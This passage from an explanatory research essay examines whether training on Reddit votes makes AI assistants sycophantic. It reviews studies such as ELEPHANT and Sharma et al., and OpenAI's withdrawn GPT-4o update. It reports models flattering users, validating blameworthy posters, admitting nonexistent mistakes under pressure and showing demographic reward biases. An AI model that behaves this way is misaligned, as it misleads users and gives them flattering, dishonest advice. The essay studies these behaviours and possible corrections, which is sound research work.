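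They argue that each community needs its own model, but their best evidence is weak. ModernBERT reached 0.73 when trained on all 15 subreddits together and averaged 0.74 when trained on each separately. Adding community names in ComPO also produced only a small gain. In both cases, communities may share many tastes, or a comment's vocabulary may reveal where it came from.

The paper's SHAP analysis, which divides a model's prediction among the features that produced it, does show that communities have different tastes. Polite, supportive and agreeable language was the strongest sign of a high score in advice subreddits (+0.121), but counted slightly against comments in politics (−0.029) and gaming (−0.056). Talking about oneself helped in advice (+0.098) and hurt in science (−0.070). A model trained on all of these votes could learn both patterns and apply one or the other depending on how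 a question is worded.

Political comments were the easiest to predict, with an AUROC of 0.76. The researchers suggest that valued political comments may have more consistent patterns, such as civility and good reasoning. Their feature analysis doesn't fit this well, since prosocial language and words associated with reasoning counted slightly against political comments, while readability counted in their favour. Voting by agreement could also explain the result, because a comment's wording often reveals which side it takes. The study has no labels for stance, so its data can't show which explanation is right.

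The negative figure for agreeable language in politics isn't evidence against that explanation, because the feature detects agreement expressed in the comment, such as "you're right", rather than whether readers agreed with the comment.

### The same reply with a different introduction

A reward model can also learn to respond to who seems to be speaking. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) tested this by adding "I am a woman." to the front of one of two identical replies and having a reward model pick the better one. The advice is the same in both, so an unbiased model should pick each about half the time.

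A Llama 2 7B reward model trained on SHP's pairs from r/legaladvice chose a reply beginning with "I am a woman." over the same reply without that sentence in 98.8% of cases. "I am a man." also beat the unmarked reply 93.0% of the time, so the model apparently favored replies that began with a personal statement. It also favored the woman's version over the man's in 90.5% of direct comparisons. In a similar test, "I am black." beat "I am white." 79.4% of the time.

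The prefixes could also override the quality of the advice. Without them, the model agreed with the voters on 79.05% of pairs. Adding "I am a woman." to only the losing reply lowered agreement by about 18 percentage points, while adding it to only the winning reply raised agreement by about 9.

To find the source of the bias, the researchers tested the underlying language models before any preference training. The models ranked demographic terms differently. Flan-T5-Large, for instance, ranked "white" above "hispanic", while Falcon-7B did the reverse. After training on SHP, their rankings became similar, with "woman" above "man" and "black" above the other racial labels. This is good evidence that the bias came from the vote data.

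A model trained on Reddit votes may score a legal reply higher when it opens by saying the writer is a woman, but this doesn't show that voters favour women in legal discussions. Few real replies open that way, and a model's scores for unusual text can exaggerate or distort a weak pattern in its training data. Replies by women in r/legaladvice might also differ in other ways that voters liked.

The researchers repeated the test with Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, in which people compare replies written by AI systems, and got a different result. Reward models trained on that data generally preferred no gender prefix, perhaps because a machine claiming to be a woman or a man sounds odd. Reddit votes and ratings of an assistant's replies can therefore train models to judge the same sentence in opposite ways.

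The bias was fairly easy to reduce. Kumar, He and colleagues added three altered versions of each training pair, keeping the original label but putting random prefixes on both replies. The prefixes then gave the model no information about which reply had won, and their effect on accuracy fell sharply with little loss of overall performance. Training with gender prefixes also reduced the effect of racial ones, and vice versa.

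### A version for political cues

The study didn't test political identities, but its method would work for them with a few changes. Putting "I am a conservative." in front of a reply would show whether the reward model favours advice from one side. To find out whether the model adapts to its audience, a researcher would keep the replies the same and change the prompt.

Suppose a post asks whether the government should forgive student debt, and two equally careful replies take opposite sides. When the prompt names r/Conservative, a reward model gives the reply against forgiveness 2.0 and the reply in favour 0.5, a lead of 1.5 points. When the prompt names r/AskALiberal instead, the scores are 0.8 and 1.1, so the reply against forgiveness trails by 0.3. Changing only the subreddit name has moved the lead by 1.8 points. If one reply were better written, that would have little effect on the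 size of this shift, because it would raise the reply's score under both names.

This would measure how well the model predicts a community's view. To separate the asker from the voters, the researcher could also add a sentence about the person who wrote the post:

| Community named in the prompt | Asker's statement | If the model follows the voters | If it follows the asker |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/Conservative | "I am a conservative." | Against forgiveness | Against forgiveness |
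| r/Conservative | "I am a liberal." | Against forgiveness | For forgiveness |
| r/AskALiberal | "I am a conservative." | For forgiveness | Against forgiveness |
| r/AskALiberal | "I am a liberal." | For forgiveness | For forgiveness |

The explanations predict different results only in the two middle rows. A test that always matched the asker to the community would give the same result whether the model favoured replies that suited the asker or replies that suited the community. The researcher would also need a neutral sentence for comparison, such as "I am a gardener", because the r/legaladvice model favoured replies that opened with either gender statement.

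To check whether a model has adopted a community's opinion, a researcher has to prompt it without naming the community or hinting at who is asking. A model trained on r/Conservative's votes might still argue against debt forgiveness, but it could have learned this from the text of the comments rather than the votes. The researcher could test this by training a second copy on the same pairs of comments with the winners chosen at random. The text would be the same for both copies, so if only the first argued against forgiveness, the votes would be the likely cause.

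## Whether vote data makes assistants agree with their users

People who vote by agreement reward replies that match their own opinions, whatever the asker thinks. Training on their votes can still teach an assistant to agree with its user in two situations. In the first, most askers share the voters' opinions, so a reply that pleases the voters usually pleases the asker too. In the second, the prompt reveals which group of voters the user belongs to, and the model learns to give the answer that group favors.

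### The argument in numbers

Suppose that each preference pair contains one reply that supports the asker's opinion and one that opposes it, and that voters always prefer the reply on their own side. If q is the share of posts whose asker holds the prevailing view, the reply that agrees with the asker wins that same share of the pairs. A reward model that could detect only whether a reply agrees with the asker would learn to give agreement a lead of

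log(q / (1 − q)).

If q is 0.5, the lead is zero, and the model learns nothing from the votes about whether to agree with the asker. If q is 0.9, agreement leads by about 2.2 points. If q is 0.3, agreement trails by about 0.85 points, and the model learns to contradict the asker.

Real reward models can detect much more, which changes the result for a single partisan forum. On these assumptions, a reward model trained only on r/Conservative can rank every pair of replies correctly by preferring the conservative one, whoever is asking. An assistant trained with it would be politically biased but not sycophantic, and would keep telling liberal users they were wrong.

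Now suppose the developer adds an equally large liberal forum for balance, and 90% of the askers in each forum hold the local view.

| What the reward model prefers | Pairs it gets right |
|---|---:|
| The conservative reply, always | 50% |
| The reply that agrees with the asker | 90% |
| The reply that suits the community named in the prompt | 100% |

If the prompts don't name the community, the asker's own words are the best remaining clue to which answers it upvotes. A balanced mixture of one-sided forums could therefore teach sycophancy better than any one of them alone. Users of an assistant rarely mention a subreddit, but they often mention their job or what they think of the president.

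The example exaggerates the incentive, because voters also care about quality and because both replies in a pair will often take the same side in a one-sided forum.

### Three forums

In a partisan subreddit, the asker and the voters usually agree, though there seems to be no good count of how often. When the model conditioned on subreddit names recommended National Review and Fox News to a user of r/Conservative, its answer probably suited both the user and the voters, so we can't tell from this example which of them it had learned to agree with. Forums for questions to a political group may be different. A conservative might post in r/AskALiberal to learn what liberals think, and voters there might reward replies that contradict him.

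On r/ChangeMyView, where direct replies have to challenge the post, both replies in a pair normally oppose the asker. A model in preference training learns from the differences between the two replies, so these pairs do little to make it more or less agreeable. Training a model to imitate the winning replies, however, would teach it to oppose the user, and with enough r/ChangeMyView comments it might argue with everyone.

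r/AmITheAsshole separates the two audiences most clearly. People who post about a conflict there usually hope to hear that they weren't in the wrong. The voters have no stake in the conflict and can reward a reply that blames the asker.

Vote data doesn't always make assistants agree with their users. An early version of *ELEPHANT* (2025), a study of sycophancy, cites research by O'Brien (2020) which found that r/AmITheAsshole clears a disproportionate share of posters, though it notes that other critics find Reddit users too harsh. If the forum cleared 70% of posters, a model that always sided with the poster would match the verdict 70% of the time. To do better, it would have to learn to recognise bad behaviour from one person's account of it. The forum's votes might therefore teach some sycophancy as a shortcut, though a more capable model should need the shortcut less.

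### Models compared with top-voted comments

In *ELEPHANT*, the final version of that study, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models for "social sycophancy", which they define as excessive protection of a user's desired self-image. They looked for replies that validated the user's feelings, avoided clear guidance, or accepted the user's account of the situation without questioning it. GPT-4o classified each reply, and its labels agreed with those of human annotators at least 83% of the time.

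The researchers used 3,027 general requests for advice that people had already answered. They also used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole in which the community had blamed the poster, each with its top-voted comment.

| Behaviour | Models, general advice | People, general advice | Models' excess over top comments where voters blamed the poster |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Validates the user | 72% | 22% | +50 points |
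| Avoids clear guidance | 84% | 21% | +57 points |
| Accepts the user's framing | 88% | 60% | +34 points |

The models were much gentler than the top-voted comments. Some of this difference is tone, since Reddit comments are often blunt, and an assistant can say that a user's frustration is understandable before telling him he was wrong. The r/AmITheAsshole comparison also includes only posters the community blamed, so the top comments were likely to be severe. However, one model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, validated these posters about as often as the human comments did and accepted their framing less often.

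A separate test depends less on whether Reddit's verdicts are right. Cheng, Yu and their co-authors took 1,591 posts whose writers Reddit users had cleared, had GPT-4o retell each story from the other person's side, and asked the models to judge both versions. A consistent judge shouldn't clear both narrators, but on average the models did so 48% of the time. The rate was 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5, and 68% for a Llama model with eight billion parameters.

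Those figures may be too high. Wang's student project, *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, found that 52% of the retold posts had lost important details. If a retelling leaves out what the narrator did wrong, a model may be right to clear both people. When Wang used only the faithful retellings, the measured rate of sycophancy fell by 13 percentage points but remained substantial. Cheng, Yu and colleagues ran their tests between March and September 2025, so the results may not describe current models.

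The most relevant finding for vote data is that top-voted comments were less sycophantic than the models. Most of these models' training isn't public, so the comparison can't show what caused their behaviour. But it counts against the idea that votes always favour flattery. Training these models to imitate the top-voted comments should make them less sycophantic.

Cheng, Yu and colleagues tried something close to this. They generated pairs of replies in which one validated the user and the other didn't. They labelled the validating reply as preferred if the human response to the same post validated the person, and the other reply if it didn't. Training the small Llama model on these labels with DPO cut its excess validation from 58 points to −3 on posts where voters had blamed the poster. On general advice it fell from 59 points to −12, so the model now validated people less often than human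 advisers did.

The labels came from a deliberate test for validation, so this encouraging result doesn't show what a model would learn from raw scores. Only the r/AmITheAsshole posts came with comments chosen for their votes. The same method also did little to stop the model from accepting a user's framing. Its excess on the posts where voters had blamed the author rose from 35 points to 41. This may be because a model has to understand a situation better to question its premise than to drop a sympathetic phrase.

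### The nearest thing to a direct test

A direct test would be to train a model on the SHP dataset and measure its sycophancy before and after. A limited search found no study that did this with SHP or a similar set of votes. Researchers still train on SHP. For example, *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) uses SHP pairs from four subreddits, on academia, baking, engineering and philosophy.

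Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, came closest, by measuring the data instead of a model trained on it. They used SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, three small models whose developers have released nearly all of the training data. While a model reads text, its internal state at any point is a long list of numbers. The researchers gave each model 450 questions in which a user describes himself and states an opinion, each followed by an answer that either agreed with him or didn't. The average difference between the model's internal states for the two kinds of answer gave them a "direction" for sycophancy. They could then measure how far any other text moved the model in that direction.

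They applied this to 1,000 random SHP pairs in which one score was at least twice the other. The table compares the average gap between preferred and rejected replies in SHP with the gap in the data each model's developers used for preference training.

| Model used for measuring | Gap in SHP | Gap in the model's own preference data | SHP pairs in which the preferred reply was more sycophantic |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
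| SmolLM3 | 0.006 | 0.025 | 52.3% |
| OLMo 3 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 52.6% |
| Tülu 3 | 0.007 | 0.021 | 52.0% |

Reddit's voters therefore preferred replies that were slightly more sycophantic, but the gap was only a quarter to a half as large as in the other preference data. Chance could explain the percentages in the last column, which are close to 50%, but the average gaps are statistically distinguishable from zero. All three rows use the same sample of pairs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

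The average could also hide large differences between communities. Much of SHP is about subjects such as cooking and engineering, where the asker may have no opinion to flatter. SHP includes no partisan political forums, where voting by agreement would most plausibly teach an assistant to agree with its user. Yang and colleagues don't report the results by subreddit.

The measure is imperfect. To check it, the researchers pushed each model's internal state along its direction and had another model rate the resulting answers for sycophancy from 0 to 100. The rating rose by 26.5 points for SmolLM3 and 20.2 for Tülu 3, but by only 0.8 for OLMo 3. The directions also come from multiple-choice questions about opinions, so they may miss subtler flattery in a Reddit comment.

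### When users rate their own answers

Much of the early evidence on sycophancy concerns ratings by people acting as the user. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When a user responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often backed down, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%.

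To find a cause, Sharma and colleagues examined 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's helpfulness data, where paid workers had chosen one reply from each pair. They used GPT-4 to compare the replies on 23 features, such as how truthful or empathetic they were, and then estimated how much each feature affected the workers' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which reply a worker preferred. But no single feature changed the probability that a reply was chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and the workers also favoured truthful replies. When the researchers optimised replies against the reward model behind Claude 2, some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

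People may prefer an agreeable reply because the user was right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore classifies users' claims as well as the replies. For each dataset, the paper subtracts the share of pairs in which the preferred reply was less agreeable than the other from the share in which it was more agreeable. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data and 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare two models' answers to their own questions. It was 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset built to capture diverse values across five countries.

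The differences were often large when users had made valid factual claims, where agreement was appropriate, but they didn't disappear when users were wrong. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, voters on Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while annotators for Community Alignment slightly favoured the less agreeable one. This fits the idea that people are poor judges of flattery aimed at themselves. But the datasets also differ in their questions, models and instructions to raters, so the contrast can't isolate the effect of who was rating.

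OpenAI used such ratings on a much larger scale in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It withdrew the update within days because the model flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and acknowledged that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

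The update had done well in OpenAI's standard evaluations and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. OpenAI had changed several things at once, so its account doesn't prove that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings caused the problem. Still, these ratings can reward flattery much more directly than Reddit votes can, because the person being flattered also casts the vote.

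Upvotes on r/AmITheAsshole nearly always come from people other than the one who posted the story. These bystanders can compare a comment like "you did nothing wrong" with the story, and they have no self-image to protect. A study in *Science* suggests how much this might matter. All eleven models tested endorsed users' actions more often than people did, exceeding the human rate of 39% by 38 to 55 percentage points, according to a chart in The Decoder.

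But bystanders can also like kindness. In the VASTU data, supportive and agreeable language was the strongest sign of a high score in advice subreddits. A model trained on such votes could learn to comfort people, even if none of the voters wanted comfort themselves.

### Sycophancy before preference training

Perhaps neither kind of rating is the main reason assistants agree with their users. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022) gave models a short biography of a user, such as a liberal from San Francisco, followed by a question about politics, philosophy or AI research. Larger models were more likely to give the answer the user would favour. On questions about philosophy and AI research, the largest models matched the user's view more than 90% of the time.

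The amount of reinforcement learning from human feedback made little difference, and models that had received none were about as sycophantic as the rest. Perez and his co-authors thought this might be expected, because the internet text that models first learn from includes conversations between like-minded people on sites such as Reddit. If so, Reddit would contribute to sycophancy even without vote data. A model that has read thousands of threads in which conservatives agree with each other could learn that a conservative remark usually gets a conservative reply.

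Nobody has tested this explanation by removing such threads from the training text, and there is a simpler one. A model that only predicts text may treat the biography as a description of whoever is about to answer. If a passage begins with a liberal introducing herself, a liberal answer is the likely continuation, so the model could give one without having learned to please people.

Yang and colleagues tracked sycophancy through each stage of training in the same three model families. In supervised fine-tuning, the stage before preference training, a model learns to imitate example answers to instructions. The researchers tested whether the models abandoned correct answers under pressure, whether they echoed a user's opinions, and how they did on parts of *ELEPHANT*. Three tests on three families give nine comparisons of a model just before and just after preference training.

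In every comparison, the model's sycophancy score before preference training was at least 92% of its score afterward, and on average the two were about equal. Preference training raised the score in four comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points, lowered it in four others, by up to 5.8 points, and left it unchanged in one. The largest increase was in how often Tülu 3 echoed users' opinions, which rose from 84.8% to 92.0%.

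The models that had only learned to predict text already echoed a user's opinions 71% to 72% of the time, where 50% would be neutral. This fits Perez and colleagues' result. The models' social sycophancy started lower, at 41% to 53%, and rose to between 75% and 84% by the end of supervised fine-tuning. Imitating example answers seems to teach a model the polite, validating manner that *ELEPHANT* measures.

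This is good evidence that sycophancy can arise without preference training. It is much weaker evidence about human votes, because these models' preference data seem to contain none. The datasets have names such as "llm_judged", "multiturn_synthetic_context" and "delta_learning", and one name lists a large and a small Qwen model. These names suggest that the comparisons came from AI systems, not Reddit scores. Preference training added little sycophancy in these models, but training on votes from partisan forums might have a different result.

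Human ratings may also have influenced the earlier stage. Many of the example answers came from leading commercial models that had already been through preference training, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't trace this influence. If users' ratings made a commercial model flattering, a smaller model could learn to flatter by imitating it, and would appear to have become sycophantic before its own preference training. The models in all three families are also small, with three to eight billion parameters.

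### Separating agreement from quality in training

A developer who wants to use votes without teaching agreement could label each reply's stance. Let V be 1 if a reply takes the voters' side and 0 if it doesn't, and let A be the same for the asker's side. The reward model would then learn

score = quality + a × V + b × A,

where a and b measure how much agreement with each audience helps a reply. The developer would train on the full score but steer the assistant with the quality term alone.

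Suppose the member of the frugal-living subreddit who hoped to hear that he should lease a car gets two replies. The one that tells him to buy a used car has a full score of 2.0, and the one that explains how a lease could suit him has a full score of 1.1. If a is 1.2 and b is zero, the used-car reply has a quality of 0.8, and the lease reply ranks higher.

The method needs posts where the asker and the voters disagree. In a forum where they always agree, V and A are identical, and no amount of data can separate their effects. r/AmITheAsshole would be useful because its voters side with some askers and not others.

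Correcting for agreement also risks removing too much. When voters know the subject, the popular side is often correct, so removing the effect of agreement would also remove some of the accuracy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking whether the user's claims are valid and rebalancing the data accordingly, so that a model still learns to agree with people who are right, but they didn't train a model on data adjusted this way. Crude corrections can go too far. When Cheng, Yu and colleagues told GPT-4o to be less accepting of users' framing where appropriate, it went from accepting the framing 34 points more often than human advisers to 58 points less often.

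Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested a more targeted correction for reward models. They had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one fault, such as flattery or needless length, and added pairs that marked the exaggerated version as worse. Retraining on these pairs reduced the reward models' average rate of disagreement with the human majority from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average covers five faults, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement concerned sycophancy. Before retraining, the reward models' preference for sycophantic replies was already close to people's.

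Replacing voters with an AI judge could make assistants more sycophantic. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that three commercial models, used as judges, chose the sycophantic version of an answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The judge's instructions can also favor sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The criteria for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong."

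They then trained a small Llama model with criteria that emphasised each of 20 such values, and with opposite criteria for comparison. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the first set and 36.9% with the second. The researchers had picked values likely to cause trouble, but randomly chosen values increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

### Approval from people who disagree

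Another option is to train on bridging ratings, which favour replies that people in opposing camps agree are helpful. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) propose "reinforcement learning from community feedback", in which AI systems write notes for Community Notes and learn from how people with different viewpoints rate them. This is mainly a proposal, and the best related evidence comes from *Supernotes* (2024), which used a model trained on past ratings to choose AI-written notes that a varied group of raters would probably find helpful. In an experiment with 100 posts, participants preferred the chosen note to the best existing one about 75% of the time.

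Bridging should weaken the link between a user's politics and the reply that wins. Praise for a conservative's opinion on taxes may please conservative raters, but it would also need some approval from liberals to win. Bridging offers less protection against flattery that isn't political. If someone asks whether his novel is any good, raters from both camps might enjoy a generous answer, and bridging would reward it.

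A note on a misleading post also serves a narrower purpose than an assistant, which has to answer questions on subjects as different as grief and spreadsheets. And existing Reddit scores don't include the individual votes that bridging requires.

### Limits on what a model knows about its audience

Conditioning a model on a community steers it toward answers that community would approve of, so an obvious precaution is to do this only when a user asks for the community's view. No one has directly tested whether this precaution reduces sycophancy, but research on personal profiles suggests that information about the audience affects sycophancy.

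Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models messages designed to elicit inappropriate agreement with a particular fictional user. When a one-paragraph profile of that user came directly before the message, inappropriate agreement rose by 7 percentage points on average. It rose in every model, by as little as 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus and as much as 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person made little difference, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the increase. When a long conversation about science and mathematics came between the matching profile and the message, agreement was only 2.4 points higher than with no added context. The users and messages were artificial, so these figures don't show how often real profiles cause inappropriate agreement.

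A developer could also rewrite prompts in the third person, so that "I refused to help my mother" becomes a story about somebody else. When Cheng, Yu and colleagues did this, GPT-4o's excess validation fell from 76 points to 32 on posts where Reddit had blamed the author. But the model still cleared both sides of a conflict in 35% of cases, down from 40%, so the change affected its tone more than its judgement.

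Leaving community names out of the training data might make a model agree with its users more. In the example with two opposing forums, a model that can't see the forum's name has to guess it from the asker's opinions, so it does best by agreeing with the asker. A developer could keep the names during training and then give the finished assistant a neutral label. This might stop the assistant from favouring any community, or it might make it guess the community from whatever the user has revealed. Adding the neutral label as a third condition in the experiment that varies the community and the asker separately could show which of these happens.
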